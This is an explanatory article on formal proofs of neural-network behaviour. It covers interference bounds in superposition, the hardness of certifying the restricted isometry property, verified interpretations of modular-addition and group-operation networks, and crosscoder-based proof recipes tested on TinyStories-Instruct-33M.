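The second row follows from an exact result of Li and colleagues. Once the vector stored in the layer is fixed, the readings of the inactive features are independent normal draws with the same standard deviation, here about 0.3. The largest of 100,000 such draws is about 4.4 standard deviations, or 1.4. Since an active feature reads about 1, some inactive feature will look more active than the active ones, and about 5,700 will read above 0.5. Interference of 0.3 is therefore too large for a layer that has to read all 100,000 features correctly, even though it is small for a single reading.

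In the third row, interference is largest when the 100 active features are the ones that overlap most with the feature being read. The top 100 of 100,000 normal draws average about 3.4 standard deviations, so the interference is 100 × 3.4 × 0.032 ≈ 11. If the features can be active in any combination, some input produces this much interference, so the bound of 21 is only about twice the true worst case. Most of the gap between 0.3 and 21 comes from the difference between ordinary inputs and the worst possible one.

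Choosing the directions more carefully would not remove that worst case. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the width is at least nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once. For 100 active features, that means a width of around 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The bounds also fail to guarantee correct readings even when the layer works well. With 10 active features instead of 100, typical interference is 0.1, and on about 97% of random inputs all 100,000 readings are on the correct side of 0.5. But the bound from the largest overlap is 2.1, and the worst possible set of 10 features produces interference of about 1.25, both larger than the signal. The largest overlap alone can guarantee correct readings only when at most two features are active.

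Probabilistic bounds can also be too high, but by much less. Li and colleagues studied a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of m features, using a fixed threshold halfway between the "on" and "off" scores. When k is very small compared with m, the layer needs about 16k ln m dimensions for the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero, but 8k ln m are enough for every output to be right with high probability. This is because the gates share the same feature readings, so errors cluster on a few rare draws that raise the average.

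### What a tighter bound costs

A program can use the actual overlaps instead of the single worst one. Computing each overlap takes 1,000 multiplications, so computing them for all pairs of features takes about 5 × 10¹². That is 50,000 times the number of steps needed to read the 10⁸ numbers that define the directions. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of features, which is also a problem for proofs that use crosscoder features.

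If the program has all the overlaps, it can add up the 100 largest for each feature, but this only reduces the bound from 21 to about 11. Any further improvement needs a separate proof about which features are active together, and the program cannot check all of the about 10³⁴² possible sets of 100 features one by one.

Gross told Filan that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but that establishing how close to perpendicular they are requires computing all the pairwise dot products. He said a faster method would require either solving open problems in theoretical computer science or choosing the directions systematically so that their overlaps are easy to bound. Training might suppress useless noise, but interference often comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so it can't simply be set to zero. Still, he had not encountered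 anything that seemed to him a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs.

Systematic choices also have limits. In compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements, researchers have long tried to construct matrices with guaranteed small interference. For most of their constructions with M rows, the guarantees cover only signals with up to about √M active entries, and random matrices do much better. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, know of only one construction that gets past √M, and only slightly.

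### How hard is it to certify small interference?

The property that these researchers want to guarantee is the restricted isometry property (RIP). A matrix Φ has the (s, δ)-RIP if

(1 − δ)|x|² ≤ |Φx|² ≤ (1 + δ)|x|²

for every vector x with at most s nonzero entries. In a network, the columns of Φ would be the feature directions and x would hold the features' strengths. The property means that any s features together produce a vector of nearly the length they would produce if their directions were perpendicular. It also limits interference. If Φ has the property for s + 1 features, then s features of strength 1 can shift the reading of another by at most δ√s, so the bound grows with the square root of s.

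The example with 100 active features doesn't have this property for any δ below 1, because the bound would then be below 10 but the worst set produces about 11. The property can hold only when fewer features are active.

Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that deciding whether an arbitrary matrix has the restricted isometry property is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all matrices unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Deciding whether some K columns of an integer matrix are linearly dependent was already known to be NP-hard, and they showed that an efficient test for the property would solve that problem. If K columns are dependent, some combination of them cancels to zero, which violates the property. If no K columns are dependent, certain determinants are positive integers and therefore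 at least 1, which keeps every combination of K columns away from zero by a tiny but known margin.

The margin is so small that their proof uses a δ extremely close to 1, where the property requires little more than that no K columns cancel exactly. Later results are stronger. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) shows that even approximate certification is hard, assuming the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture. Ding and colleagues cite a later proof that the problem remains NP-hard even when every input either has the property or is far from having it. They add that all known algorithms for the general problem take about as long as checking every set of s columns.

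These results concern the hardest matrices, which might be rare. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) therefore considers a more lenient task. A certifier must never approve a matrix that lacks the property, but it may reject some that have it, as long as it approves most random ones. Ding and colleagues worked out how much time this takes for an M × N matrix of independent normal numbers, for any fixed δ between 0 and 1:

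- Such a matrix almost always has the property when s is up to about M/log N.
- Checking the pairwise overlaps certifies it only up to about √(M/log N).
- For s between about √M and M/log N, certification takes time of about N raised to the power s²/M, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Doubling the number of active features therefore multiplies the exponent by four.

An existing algorithm achieves this running time. To argue that no algorithm does much better, Ding and colleagues compared purely random matrices with random matrices altered to map one hidden sparse vector almost to zero. A certifier could distinguish the two kinds, since the altered matrices lack the property. They proved that no low-degree polynomial of the matrix entries can do so. Extending this result to all algorithms depends on the low-degree conjecture, under which such polynomials do as well as any algorithm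 with a comparable running time on natural problems of this type.

None of these theorems is about trained weights. Many individual matrices are easy to check even though the general problem is NP-hard, and Bandeira and colleagues point out that for small K the pairwise overlaps are sometimes enough. The average-case result assumes independent normal entries, which trained weights don't have. Training could arrange the directions in a pattern that is easier to certify, or leave a few large overlaps that break the property. The 2014 paper on approximate certification left open whether the problem stays hard for matrices with natural properties such as coherence, which measures the largest overlap.

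A compact proof also has different requirements from a certifier. It might not need the full RIP, which covers every set of s features, including sets that no input activates, and its length doesn't include the time spent finding it. The NP-hardness result still matters, because if every matrix with the RIP had a short proof of it, NP would equal coNP, which complexity theorists also doubt. But the average-case result limits only algorithms that start from the matrix alone, so it doesn't rule out a short certificate that takes a very long search to find but can be checked quickly.

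### How a network can keep its own noise small

If errors grew as fast as the bounds, deep networks that compute in superposition would not work. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows one way the errors can stay small. In its model, features are either on or off, with at most s on at once, and layers compute ANDs of pairs of features using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Interference adds a small error to each output, and if such layers simply follow one another, the error may grow exponentially with depth. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that accumulating errors restricted an earlier construction of this kind to a single layer.

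Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It works as follows:

1. The layer estimates the value of every feature from the incoming activations. Each estimate is slightly off.
2. Each neuron adds up the estimates of a random subset of the features, with a random sign for each. Without errors, the total would be a whole number, and usually 0, since few features are on.
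3. A staircase function built from ReLUs rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the error in the total is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely.
4. Later layers read a feature by averaging over the neurons connected to it, taking account of the signs. The remaining error comes from active features that happen to share neurons.

The outgoing error is smaller than the incoming error if the incoming error is small enough and a layer of width d has at most about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. By alternating the two kinds of layers, a network of width d can compute a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, and the circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width.

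The third step relies on the fact that the typical total of errors with random signs grows with the square root of their number. Suppose a neuron reads 100 features and each estimate is off by 0.01. With random signs, the typical total error is 0.1, which rounding removes. In the worst case, the errors add up to 1 and the neuron rounds to the wrong number. A proof that uses the triangle inequality therefore needs each error to be below about 0.0033, which keeps the worst-case total below about 0.33.

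Error correction can even make a layer-by-layer bound worse. The staircase is flat near whole numbers but has a slope of 3 between them, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. Ten rounding steps would multiply a bound based on this constant by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, even if each step removed all the incoming error. A better proof would have to show, for the actual weights, that the error at every neuron stays below 1/3. Rounding would then remove the error, and the bound would not grow with depth.

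Gross and colleagues cite the work of Hänni and colleagues for error correction in randomly initialised networks, but the theorem about random initialisation in that work is about computing ANDs. It shows that if a single layer with random normal weights is wide enough, every pairwise AND can almost certainly be read from its neurons with small error. To read the AND of two features, one adds the outputs of the neurons where the two have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. The error-correction layer also has random connections, but Hänni and colleagues designed its rounding function for the purpose. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* takes the theorem about random layers as a sign that such constructions may arise in ordinary networks.

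There is some evidence of error correction in trained models. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing an activation vector barely affected the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that suggest large language models correct errors in specific features. Whether small trained networks compute in superposition depends on how they are trained. In one test, a network with 50 neurons has to compute 100 sparse ReLU functions. Bhagat and colleagues argued that a network trained on the standard version of this test mostly exploits a term that mixes its inputs, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a loss function that penalises large errors more heavily does produce computation in superposition.

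### Why a guarantee about random networks is not a certificate

Most of Hänni and colleagues' theorems hold "outside negligible probability", which means that the chance of failure, over the random choice of weights or connections, shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove in this sense that random directions are nearly perpendicular, that a random layer represents the ANDs, and that an error-correction layer reduces the error. Their result for deep circuits also excludes a negligible fraction of the inputs.

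The guarantee holds for any fixed input, even one that an adversary picks, as long as the weights are drawn afterward, independently of it. An adversary who sees the weights first can search for an input on which they fail. When the number of active features is a fixed constant, there are few enough possible inputs that their small failure probabilities still add up to less than 1. Hänni and colleagues conclude that some choice of weights works for every such input, but the argument doesn't identify which one.

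A theorem about most random draws cannot serve as the argument Q in a compact proof, because its conclusion may fail for some draws and it gives no way to identify them. The same difficulty arises with random matrices in compressed sensing. Nearly all of them have the restricted isometry property, but the best known way to certify that a particular matrix has it can take an enormous amount of time.

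If the weights are random and untrained, the errors at each neuron are likely to cancel. But the theorems that show this hide constants and logarithmic factors, so they don't give a failure probability for a layer of a given size. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so they are no longer a draw from the distribution that the theorems assume. To certify a trained network with this argument, a program would have to check on the actual weights that the errors at each neuron cancel for every pattern of errors that can occur.

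## Can the troublesome part be explained instead of bounded?

Checking directly from the weights that thousands of small errors cancel takes a lot of computation. But if researchers can find out why the errors cancel, a proof only has to confirm that the reason holds for the network in question. Two follow-ups to the Max-of-K study tried this on networks with a ReLU layer, which Gross told Filan is the hardest part of a network to compress.

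In the Max-of-K networks, the matrices could be multiplied out into a single table. A ReLU between two matrices prevents this, and without some account of what the layer does, a proof has to run it on every input.

### A ReLU layer that computes an integral

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The trained network is correct on all 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. The researchers fixed the attention to weight the two numbers equally, which leaves one layer of 512 ReLU neurons as the only nonlinear part.

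Earlier work had established this layer's inputs and outputs. The network places each number a on a circle at angle ka, for a few values of k, each equal to 2π/59 times a whole-number frequency. This network mainly uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at angle k(a+b)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a−b)/2)| from the centre. To score a possible answer c, the network has to compute cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct. So the ReLU layer has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed in 2023 that it does, but only by running every input.

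Yip and colleagues worked out how the doubling happens. The input weights of most neurons fit a single wave almost perfectly, so one angle φᵢ describes how neuron i responds to the sum a + b:

ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)].

The neuron then raises the score of answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weights, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore a way of approximating an integral with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at φᵢ and whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. The integral has an exact value:

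∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

The identity holds by symmetry, because an integral over the whole circle doesn't depend on where it starts. Changing a + b only slides the first factor around the circle, so measuring φ from the new starting point moves a, b and c outside the integral. This leaves cos(k(a+b−c)) times ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ, which equals ⅔. Gross told Filan that it only remains to show that this integral is positive. The rest of the argument is the same for every input and every possible answer.

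A real network has finitely many neurons, so the proof has to bound the gap between the rectangles and the curve. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2 and worked on the second half, since the first integrates to zero. The remaining curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a rectangle meets the curve, the two differ by at most 2d. The program adds up these bounds across all the rectangles, plus a small term for angles that aren't exactly doubled. Because the slope limit is the same for all a, b and c, one calculation covers every case.

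Running the layer on every input takes on the order of 228 million operations (3,481 × 512 × 128). Computing the new bound takes time proportional to the number of weights. The table gives errors relative to the average size of the integral, so replacing the layer's output with zero would give an error of 1.

| Frequency | Actual error, from running every case | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
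| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so none is vacuous. They are also more than ten times too large.

### Why the rectangles do better than the bound

Suppose a rectangle is 0.1 wide and the curve crosses the middle of its top with slope 2. The rectangle has 0.0025 too much area in its left half and 0.0025 too little in its right half. These errors cancel, so the true error is zero, but the bound again uses the triangle inequality, which adds their sizes and gives 0.005.

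Real rectangles are also in the wrong places. The program lays them end to end around the circle, and because their widths come from trained weights, a rectangle may not cover its own neuron's angle at all. Yip and colleagues would prefer to centre each rectangle on its angle. The rectangles would then overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and an overlap next to a gap would partly compensate for it. Yip and colleagues write that they don't know how to compute these effects efficiently, and that the bounds they could get this way were too crude.

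Gross told Filan that the researchers know which points the network uses, but not how those points come to approximate the integral so well. He said that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, it turned out that he hadn't understood something about the network. Knowing that the curve repeats after half a circle did help, because it lets the program lay one half over the other and treat all the neurons as a single, finer set of rectangles. Without this step, the relative bounds would be between about 0.59 and 0.86.

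He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain the cancellation exactly for a simpler network, one with no attention that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron's output contains the wanted signal plus two unwanted waves that depend on 2φᵢ and 4φᵢ. If the neurons for each frequency are equally strong and their angles are balanced, both waves average to zero across those neurons. Two false peaks remain, at twice each input number, but are only half as high as the peak at the right answer. In a trained ReLU network that adds modulo 23, He and colleagues found these averages were all close to zero.

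With a squaring activation, a program could check this balance by computing a few averages per frequency, in time proportional to the number of neurons. ReLU produces infinitely many such waves, but their strength falls roughly as the inverse square of their frequency. In principle, a program could compute the first few dozen averages and bound the rest, which might recover some of the cancellation that Yip and colleagues' bound misses. The proof by He and colleagues covers only the idealised network, and they don't use it to certify a trained one.

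The network in the table is one of 151 that Yip and colleagues trained from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The researchers computed bounds for these 100 networks, covering 358 combinations of network and frequency. On a scale where the integral's average size is 0.85, the actual errors were all below 0.1 in 295 combinations, and the median proved bound for these was 0.40. So the finding isn't limited to one network. But the figures leave out the other 51 networks, although 27 of those had fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512.

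The bounds also fall short of a guarantee about the network's answers, because they cover only the |x|/2 half of the ReLU and only each neuron's main frequency. A full bound would have to include the other half of the ReLU, the layer's biases and the paths that bypass the layer. When the points for a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the main mechanism produces almost no signal. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates with a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which helps most in these cases but which the bounds leave out. *Interactions between crosscoder features* credits both this study and the one on groups, described next, with non-vacuous proofs, but only the one on groups bounds accuracy.

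### Reducing 14,400 inputs to one

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with a richer symmetry. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The paper's main example is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, on 40% of the 120² = 14,400 input pairs.

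The symmetry is easiest to picture with four objects, where each rearrangement corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its corners in the same way. For five objects, the corresponding shape has five corners and needs four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found sets of corners like these in the trained weights. Each neuron in a circuit belongs to an ordered pair of corners, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. A further direction, shared by every neuron in the circuit, assigns each corner a height. Given x and y, each neuron outputs how much higher one corner is than another, or zero if the first is lower.

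Changing x or y only changes which neuron compares which two corners. Since all 25 pairs are present, the full set of comparisons stays the same. This makes the circuit's scores simple to describe. For a possible answer z, let g be the rearrangement left over after undoing x and y, which is x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is correct, g leaves everything in place. For the five-cornered shape, with corners at distance one from the centre, the formula for the circuit works out, up to scale, to

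score of z = constant − 5/4 × (total height gained by the corners that g moves upward).

If z is correct, g leaves every height in place and there is no penalty. Any other g rearranges the heights, so it can't lower one corner without raising another, and as long as the five heights are different, the wrong answer scores lower. The score depends on x, y and z only through g, a property that Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. The correct answer therefore outscores the wrong ones by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and a program can find that margin by running one input.

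This is exactly true only of an idealised network. The program, which they call a verifier, deals with the difference in four steps:

1. It takes a description of the network that labels each neuron with its corners and its direction. It checks that the group really does permute the corners and that the other conditions hold, then builds idealised weights from the description.
2. It runs the idealised network once to get the margin.
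3. For each input pair, it computes an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance. On those, the real network must also give the right answer.

A wrong description can only worsen the result, so the researchers could generate several descriptions of each network automatically and keep the best one.

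The third step takes most of the time. For each input pair, the program computes the activations of the 128 neurons in both networks, but it saves time by not multiplying them by the output weights for all 120 possible answers. Instead, it uses only the lengths of vectors. The difference in the score of any answer is at most the sum of three terms:

- the largest change in the output weights for any answer, times the size of the real activations
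- the largest idealised output weights for any answer, times the size of the change in activations
- the largest change in any bias.

Multiplying two lengths allows for the worst case, where the weight errors point in exactly the same direction as the activations. If the two directions were unrelated, the true value with 128 neurons would typically be about eleven times smaller. Wu and colleagues also give a faster bound that doesn't run the hidden layer on every pair, but it is even looser.

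Skipping the last multiplication makes the verifier's leading term 120 times smaller than that of brute force. On networks this small, though, the verifier is only about three times faster in practice, taking 0.75 seconds against 2.20. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was only 50.4%, because roughly half got a bound near 100% and most of the rest got 0%.

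### Why the other networks got 0%

All 100 networks are almost perfectly accurate, so the low bounds are failures of the proof. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found 45 that the symmetry doesn't describe. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the 50.4% average across all 100, so the bounds for the 45 must have been close to zero. Those 45 networks depart from the symmetry in two ways.

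In some networks, the direction that sets the corners' heights varies from neuron to neuron. Passing a comparison from one neuron to another then changes its result, and the scores depend on the input. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training reached a poor solution.

Other networks lack neurons for some of the pairs of corners, so the sum is missing a comparison for some inputs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with part of it, much as the addition network approximates an integral with rectangles. They don't fully understand how the networks still reach high accuracy. The problem is worse for groups whose shapes have many corners relative to the group's size. For A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, 78% of the networks failed to fit. Doubling the number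 of neurons and reducing the penalty on large weights didn't noticeably help.

About ten of the 55 networks that do fit also fell short of 95%. In those, the bound on the distance must have exceeded the margin on more than 5% of inputs.

The comparison with earlier interpretations is the best evidence that the details matter. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) had already reverse-engineered this kind of network and showed that each neuron's weights come from a single representation of the group, which writes its operations as matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) had also reverse-engineered it and showed that the weights are nearly constant on certain blocks of rearrangements, called cosets. Both descriptions hold for all 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks. But when Wu and colleagues built a verifier from the coset description, it gave a bound of 0% every time. The description leaves many weights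 free, so the verifier must allow for their worst possible values. In the example they plot, the idealised margin is above zero, but the bound on the distance is larger for every input.

Wu and colleagues caution that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been harsher than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an interpretation, but a vacuous bound only weak evidence against it.

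Changing parts of a network and measuring the effect had not exposed the gap. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with several tests of this kind. In one, flipping the sign of one input's weights destroyed performance, but flipping the sign of both inputs' weights didn't. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset account can't apply because 53 is prime and the group has no blocks of the required kind. Every test changed performance in the same direction as before.

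### How an answer is computed, and why this network computes it that way

Gross told Filan that interpreting a network means explaining two things. One is how the answer can be computed, for example by doubling an angle or by comparing the heights of corners. The other is how this network's particular weights lead it to compute the answer in approximately that way.

Because of symmetry, the first of these took almost no computation. In the group networks, it took one run of the idealised network. Gross said that essentially all of the proof goes into the second, which takes about as much computation as several runs of the network.

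Part of this work is ruling out interactions that could spoil the answer, which ARC considers unworkable for large networks. Gross compared it to explaining how a person grows, where a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a deadly poison. Interpretability researchers spend little time on this kind of explanation.

The second part uses the same crude methods as before. Gross had thought that the error bounds from the Max-of-K work might be specific to that task, but they carried over unchanged to modular addition and to groups. He sees this as an advantage because the step might become routine, like the statistical tests at the end of an experiment. But the bounds are still loose, and neither study shows whether the differences between real and idealised weights come from superposition.

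The group proofs succeed because accuracy tolerates loose bounds. A bound on an error can be ten times too loose and do no harm if the right answer still has the highest score. Cross-entropy loss also depends on how confident the network is, and when Wu and colleagues tried to bound it, two different methods failed to give a meaningful result. A better interpretation can leave the proof more room for error by widening the margin or bringing the idealised weights closer to the real ones, but it doesn't explain the errors that remain.

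Addition and groups are also unusually symmetrical tasks. Filan asked whether any of this could apply to language, which is much less symmetrical. Gross answered that the symmetry in the addition network consists of two simpler facts, that some differences between inputs don't matter and that the network handles the remaining cases in the same way. He expects to find both in language, for instance in how a network treats synonyms, but these two studies don't test that. They also took a great deal of work. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* says the main obstacle to applying such proofs to larger models is that they are hard to write by hand.

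## What happens with the features of a trained language model?

In all the proofs so far, people found the network's algorithm themselves and then designed a program around it. Gross wants to replace this step with a crosscoder, because a computer can train one on any network. With a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, nobody would have to write a new proof for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which Gross co-wrote, works out the recipe for MLP layers and tests parts of it on small language models.

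The bound for a whole language model is still vacuous, but the recipe isolates one term that makes it loose, which is the extra error from several features acting on the same neuron. The researchers could measure this term in real models.

### One list of features for every layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to many layers at once. For each token, a crosscoder reads the activations aₗ of every layer l and computes a single list of feature strengths,

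u = σ(Σ Eₗaₗ + b), summed over the layers.

The function σ sets all but the strongest features to zero, so only a few are active on any token. The crosscoder then reconstructs each layer's activations as Dₗu, where the columns of Dₗ are the features' directions in layer l.

A feature therefore has one strength per token but a separate direction in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and found that most features' directions change substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature stays strong.

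The single list u is useful for a proof because it amounts to a claim about the activations in all layers at once, and a program can check that claim one layer at a time. Separate autoencoders for each layer would give separate lists, and the proof would also need an explanation of how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

### From a crosscoder to a proof

Gross described the main steps to Filan in 2025, and the team later filled in the formulas for a simplified network, whose loss is the distance between its final activations and a target y.

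1. Run the network and the crosscoder on every token of a dataset and write down which features are active and how strongly. This takes more computation than brute force, but it is part of finding the proof and doesn't count towards its length.
2. Decode the recorded features to the last layer and compute the loss from the result. This skips all the layers in between.
3. Decode the same features to the first layer and measure how far they are from the real input.
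4. Bound how far the real activations can stray from the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer, up to the last one. Add this distance to the loss from step 2.

The fourth step is the difficult one. Write fₗ for the function that layer l computes and Kₗ for its Lipschitz constant. The triangle inequality gives

|aₗ − Dₗu| ≤ Kₗ · |aₗ₋₁ − Dₗ₋₁u| + |fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu|.

The part with Kₗ is the error inherited from the previous layer, which can grow with depth, as in any layer-by-layer bound. The rest is the error this layer adds, measured by comparing the layer's output on the reconstructed activations with the output the crosscoder predicts.

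Calculating the added error directly would mean running the layer on every token, which is brute force again. To avoid this, the proof has to work feature by feature. Let gᵥ(uᵥ) be an estimate of what feature v contributes to the layer's output when its strength is uᵥ, whatever other features are active. Then the added error is at most

|fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)| + Σ |gᵥ(uᵥ) − uᵥDₗ(v)|,

where Dₗ(v) is the direction of feature v in layer l. Each term in the sum on the right depends on one feature's strength, so a program can tabulate it in advance and look up the value for each token. The remaining part is the interaction error, the difference between what the layer does to all the features together and the sum of what it does to them separately. It would vanish if the layer were linear and each gᵥ were exact.

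The theorem is more limited than the ones about small networks. The Max-of-K proofs cover every possible input, while this one covers only the average loss on a fixed collection of texts. Running the model on the texts once gives that loss directly, so the proof would mainly be useful as a test of the crosscoder.

### One feature per neuron

To get a formula for MLP layers, the researchers assume that each neuron responds to a single feature. Feature j adds cⱼ to the input of neuron k, where cⱼ is the feature's strength times the dot product of its direction with the neuron's input weights. The dominant feature i is the one with the largest |cⱼ|. With a bias β, the neuron's output on the reconstructed activations is ReLU(Σ cⱼ + β), but the proof uses ReLU(cᵢ + β). A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the sum of |cⱼ| over the other features.

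Multiplying by the size of the neuron's output weights gives the effect on the layer's output. The researchers call this the interaction metric:

I(i, j) = |wₖ| · |cⱼ| / N.

Here wₖ is the vector of the neuron's output weights, and N is the average size of the activations after the MLP, included to make layers comparable. Feature i appears in the formula only because it is dominant. The metric is the allowance we must make for feature j in the proof when we attribute the neuron to feature i.

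The allowance can be much larger than the actual error. In these invented examples the bias is zero.

| Contributions to the neuron's input | True output | Output from the dominant feature | Actual error | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, five of 0.5 and five of −0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In the third row, the neuron is off whether or not the smaller feature is present, but the proof's bound still includes that feature's contribution because the researchers bound ReLU(x) by |x|. In the last row, the small contributions cancel, but the metric is computed as if they all had the same sign. In the first row, the two features don't interact in the usual sense, since ReLU(3) + ReLU(1) = ReLU(4), and the error comes from attributing the neuron to only one of them.

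The triangle inequality loosens the bound further when the proof adds up the errors of all the neurons, and again when it adds up the single-feature errors.

The metric also differs from what the proof needs. The researchers choose each neuron's dominant feature anew for every token, but gᵥ is supposed to depend on one feature alone, and a feature's own strength doesn't show whether another feature is stronger on that token. A proof would have to fix each neuron's dominant feature in advance or spend extra computation on every token. A fixed choice can't do better than choosing the largest contribution each time, so the measurements below are for a more favourable case than a proof with fixed choices. The researchers expect they can extend the proof, because the pattern of dominant features is similar across many tokens.

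Filan asked Gross why it is enough to check pairs of features, when three or five together might do something strange. Gross answered that checking pairs already covers larger groups, through the triangle inequality, and that checking those groups directly would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof. A proof could also skip pairs and treat every feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, each would then have 99 error terms, all at their maximum size. Gross considers pairs a sensible default, but the proof can handle triples at any neuron where the metric shows that three features matter.

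### How long the proof would be

Gross estimated that checking the interactions takes the compute of one forward pass, which is one run of the model on one token, times the square of the number of features. Brute force needs one forward pass for each token in the dataset. So the proof can only be shorter than brute force if the dataset has more tokens than there are pairs of features.

The main crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has 1,536 features, so the break-even point is 1,536², or about 2.4 million tokens. Its training data consists of 2.1 million short stories. If a story averages 200 tokens, that makes 420 million tokens, about 180 times the break-even point. With a million features, the break-even point rises to 10¹² tokens, roughly the scale of a large model's training data.

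Even far beyond the break-even point, the saving is limited because the proof still requires decoding the last layer for every token and comparing the result with the right answer. In a model with only four layers, this is a sizeable part of a forward pass.

A crosscoder with more features usually gives a better reconstruction, which reduces one source of error. But doubling the number of features quadruples the number of pairs to check, and with it the size of the smallest dataset on which the proof is worth having. Checking each pair only once can also loosen the guarantee, because the program must use a single bound for every token on which the two features occur together, whatever their strengths.

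### Measurements on a story-writing model

The researchers ran their main experiments on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories from instructions. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. The crosscoder has twice as many features, about 20 of which are active on each token. It reconstructs the activations at 17 points, before and after the attention and MLP layers, and took less than three hours to train on one GPU.

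They first measured the dominant feature's share of a neuron's input, taken as a fraction of the summed absolute contributions of all active features. Averaged over neurons, layers and tokens, this share was 30%. This is well above the 5% that would result if 20 features contributed equally, but the other features make up the remaining 70%, so their absolute contributions typically add up to more than twice the dominant one's. A proof that attributes each neuron's input to its dominant feature alone would have to allow for an error larger than that feature's contribution.

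The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all non-dominant features. The penalty pushes the crosscoder towards a different list of features, in which each neuron's input comes mostly from one feature, but it leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

| Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Other contributions, relative to the dominant one |
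|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | | 2.3 |
| 60% | almost none | 0.67 |
| 80% (penalty strength 1,000) | 20% | 0.25 |
| 92% (penalty strength 2,000) | 25% | 0.09 |

The last column follows from the shares. At a share of 92%, the allowance for interaction at a typical neuron would be about a tenth of the signal.

Reconstruction loss measures the error in the reconstructed activations, but a small error can make the model's predictions much worse. So the researchers also put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measured its prediction loss. They report a fidelity score, which is 1 if the model predicts as well as it did originally and 0 if it predicts as badly as it does with the whole MLP layer set to zero.

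They ablated features separately for each neuron in the second layer, choosing the dominant feature anew for each token. In the crosscoder without a penalty, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity three times as much as removing the runner-up. With a penalty strength of 200, the ratio was eight. With a strength of 1,000, removing the dominant feature reduced fidelity by 0.38, and removing the runner-up reduced it by 0.01.

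They also did the reverse, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron, which is closer to what the proof assumes. Without the penalty, this retained 10% of the loss that the full reconstruction recovers. With a penalty strength of 200, it retained 63%. This is the clearest sign that the penalty makes the one-feature description more accurate, but it is an ablation result averaged over 10,000 tokens, not a bound.

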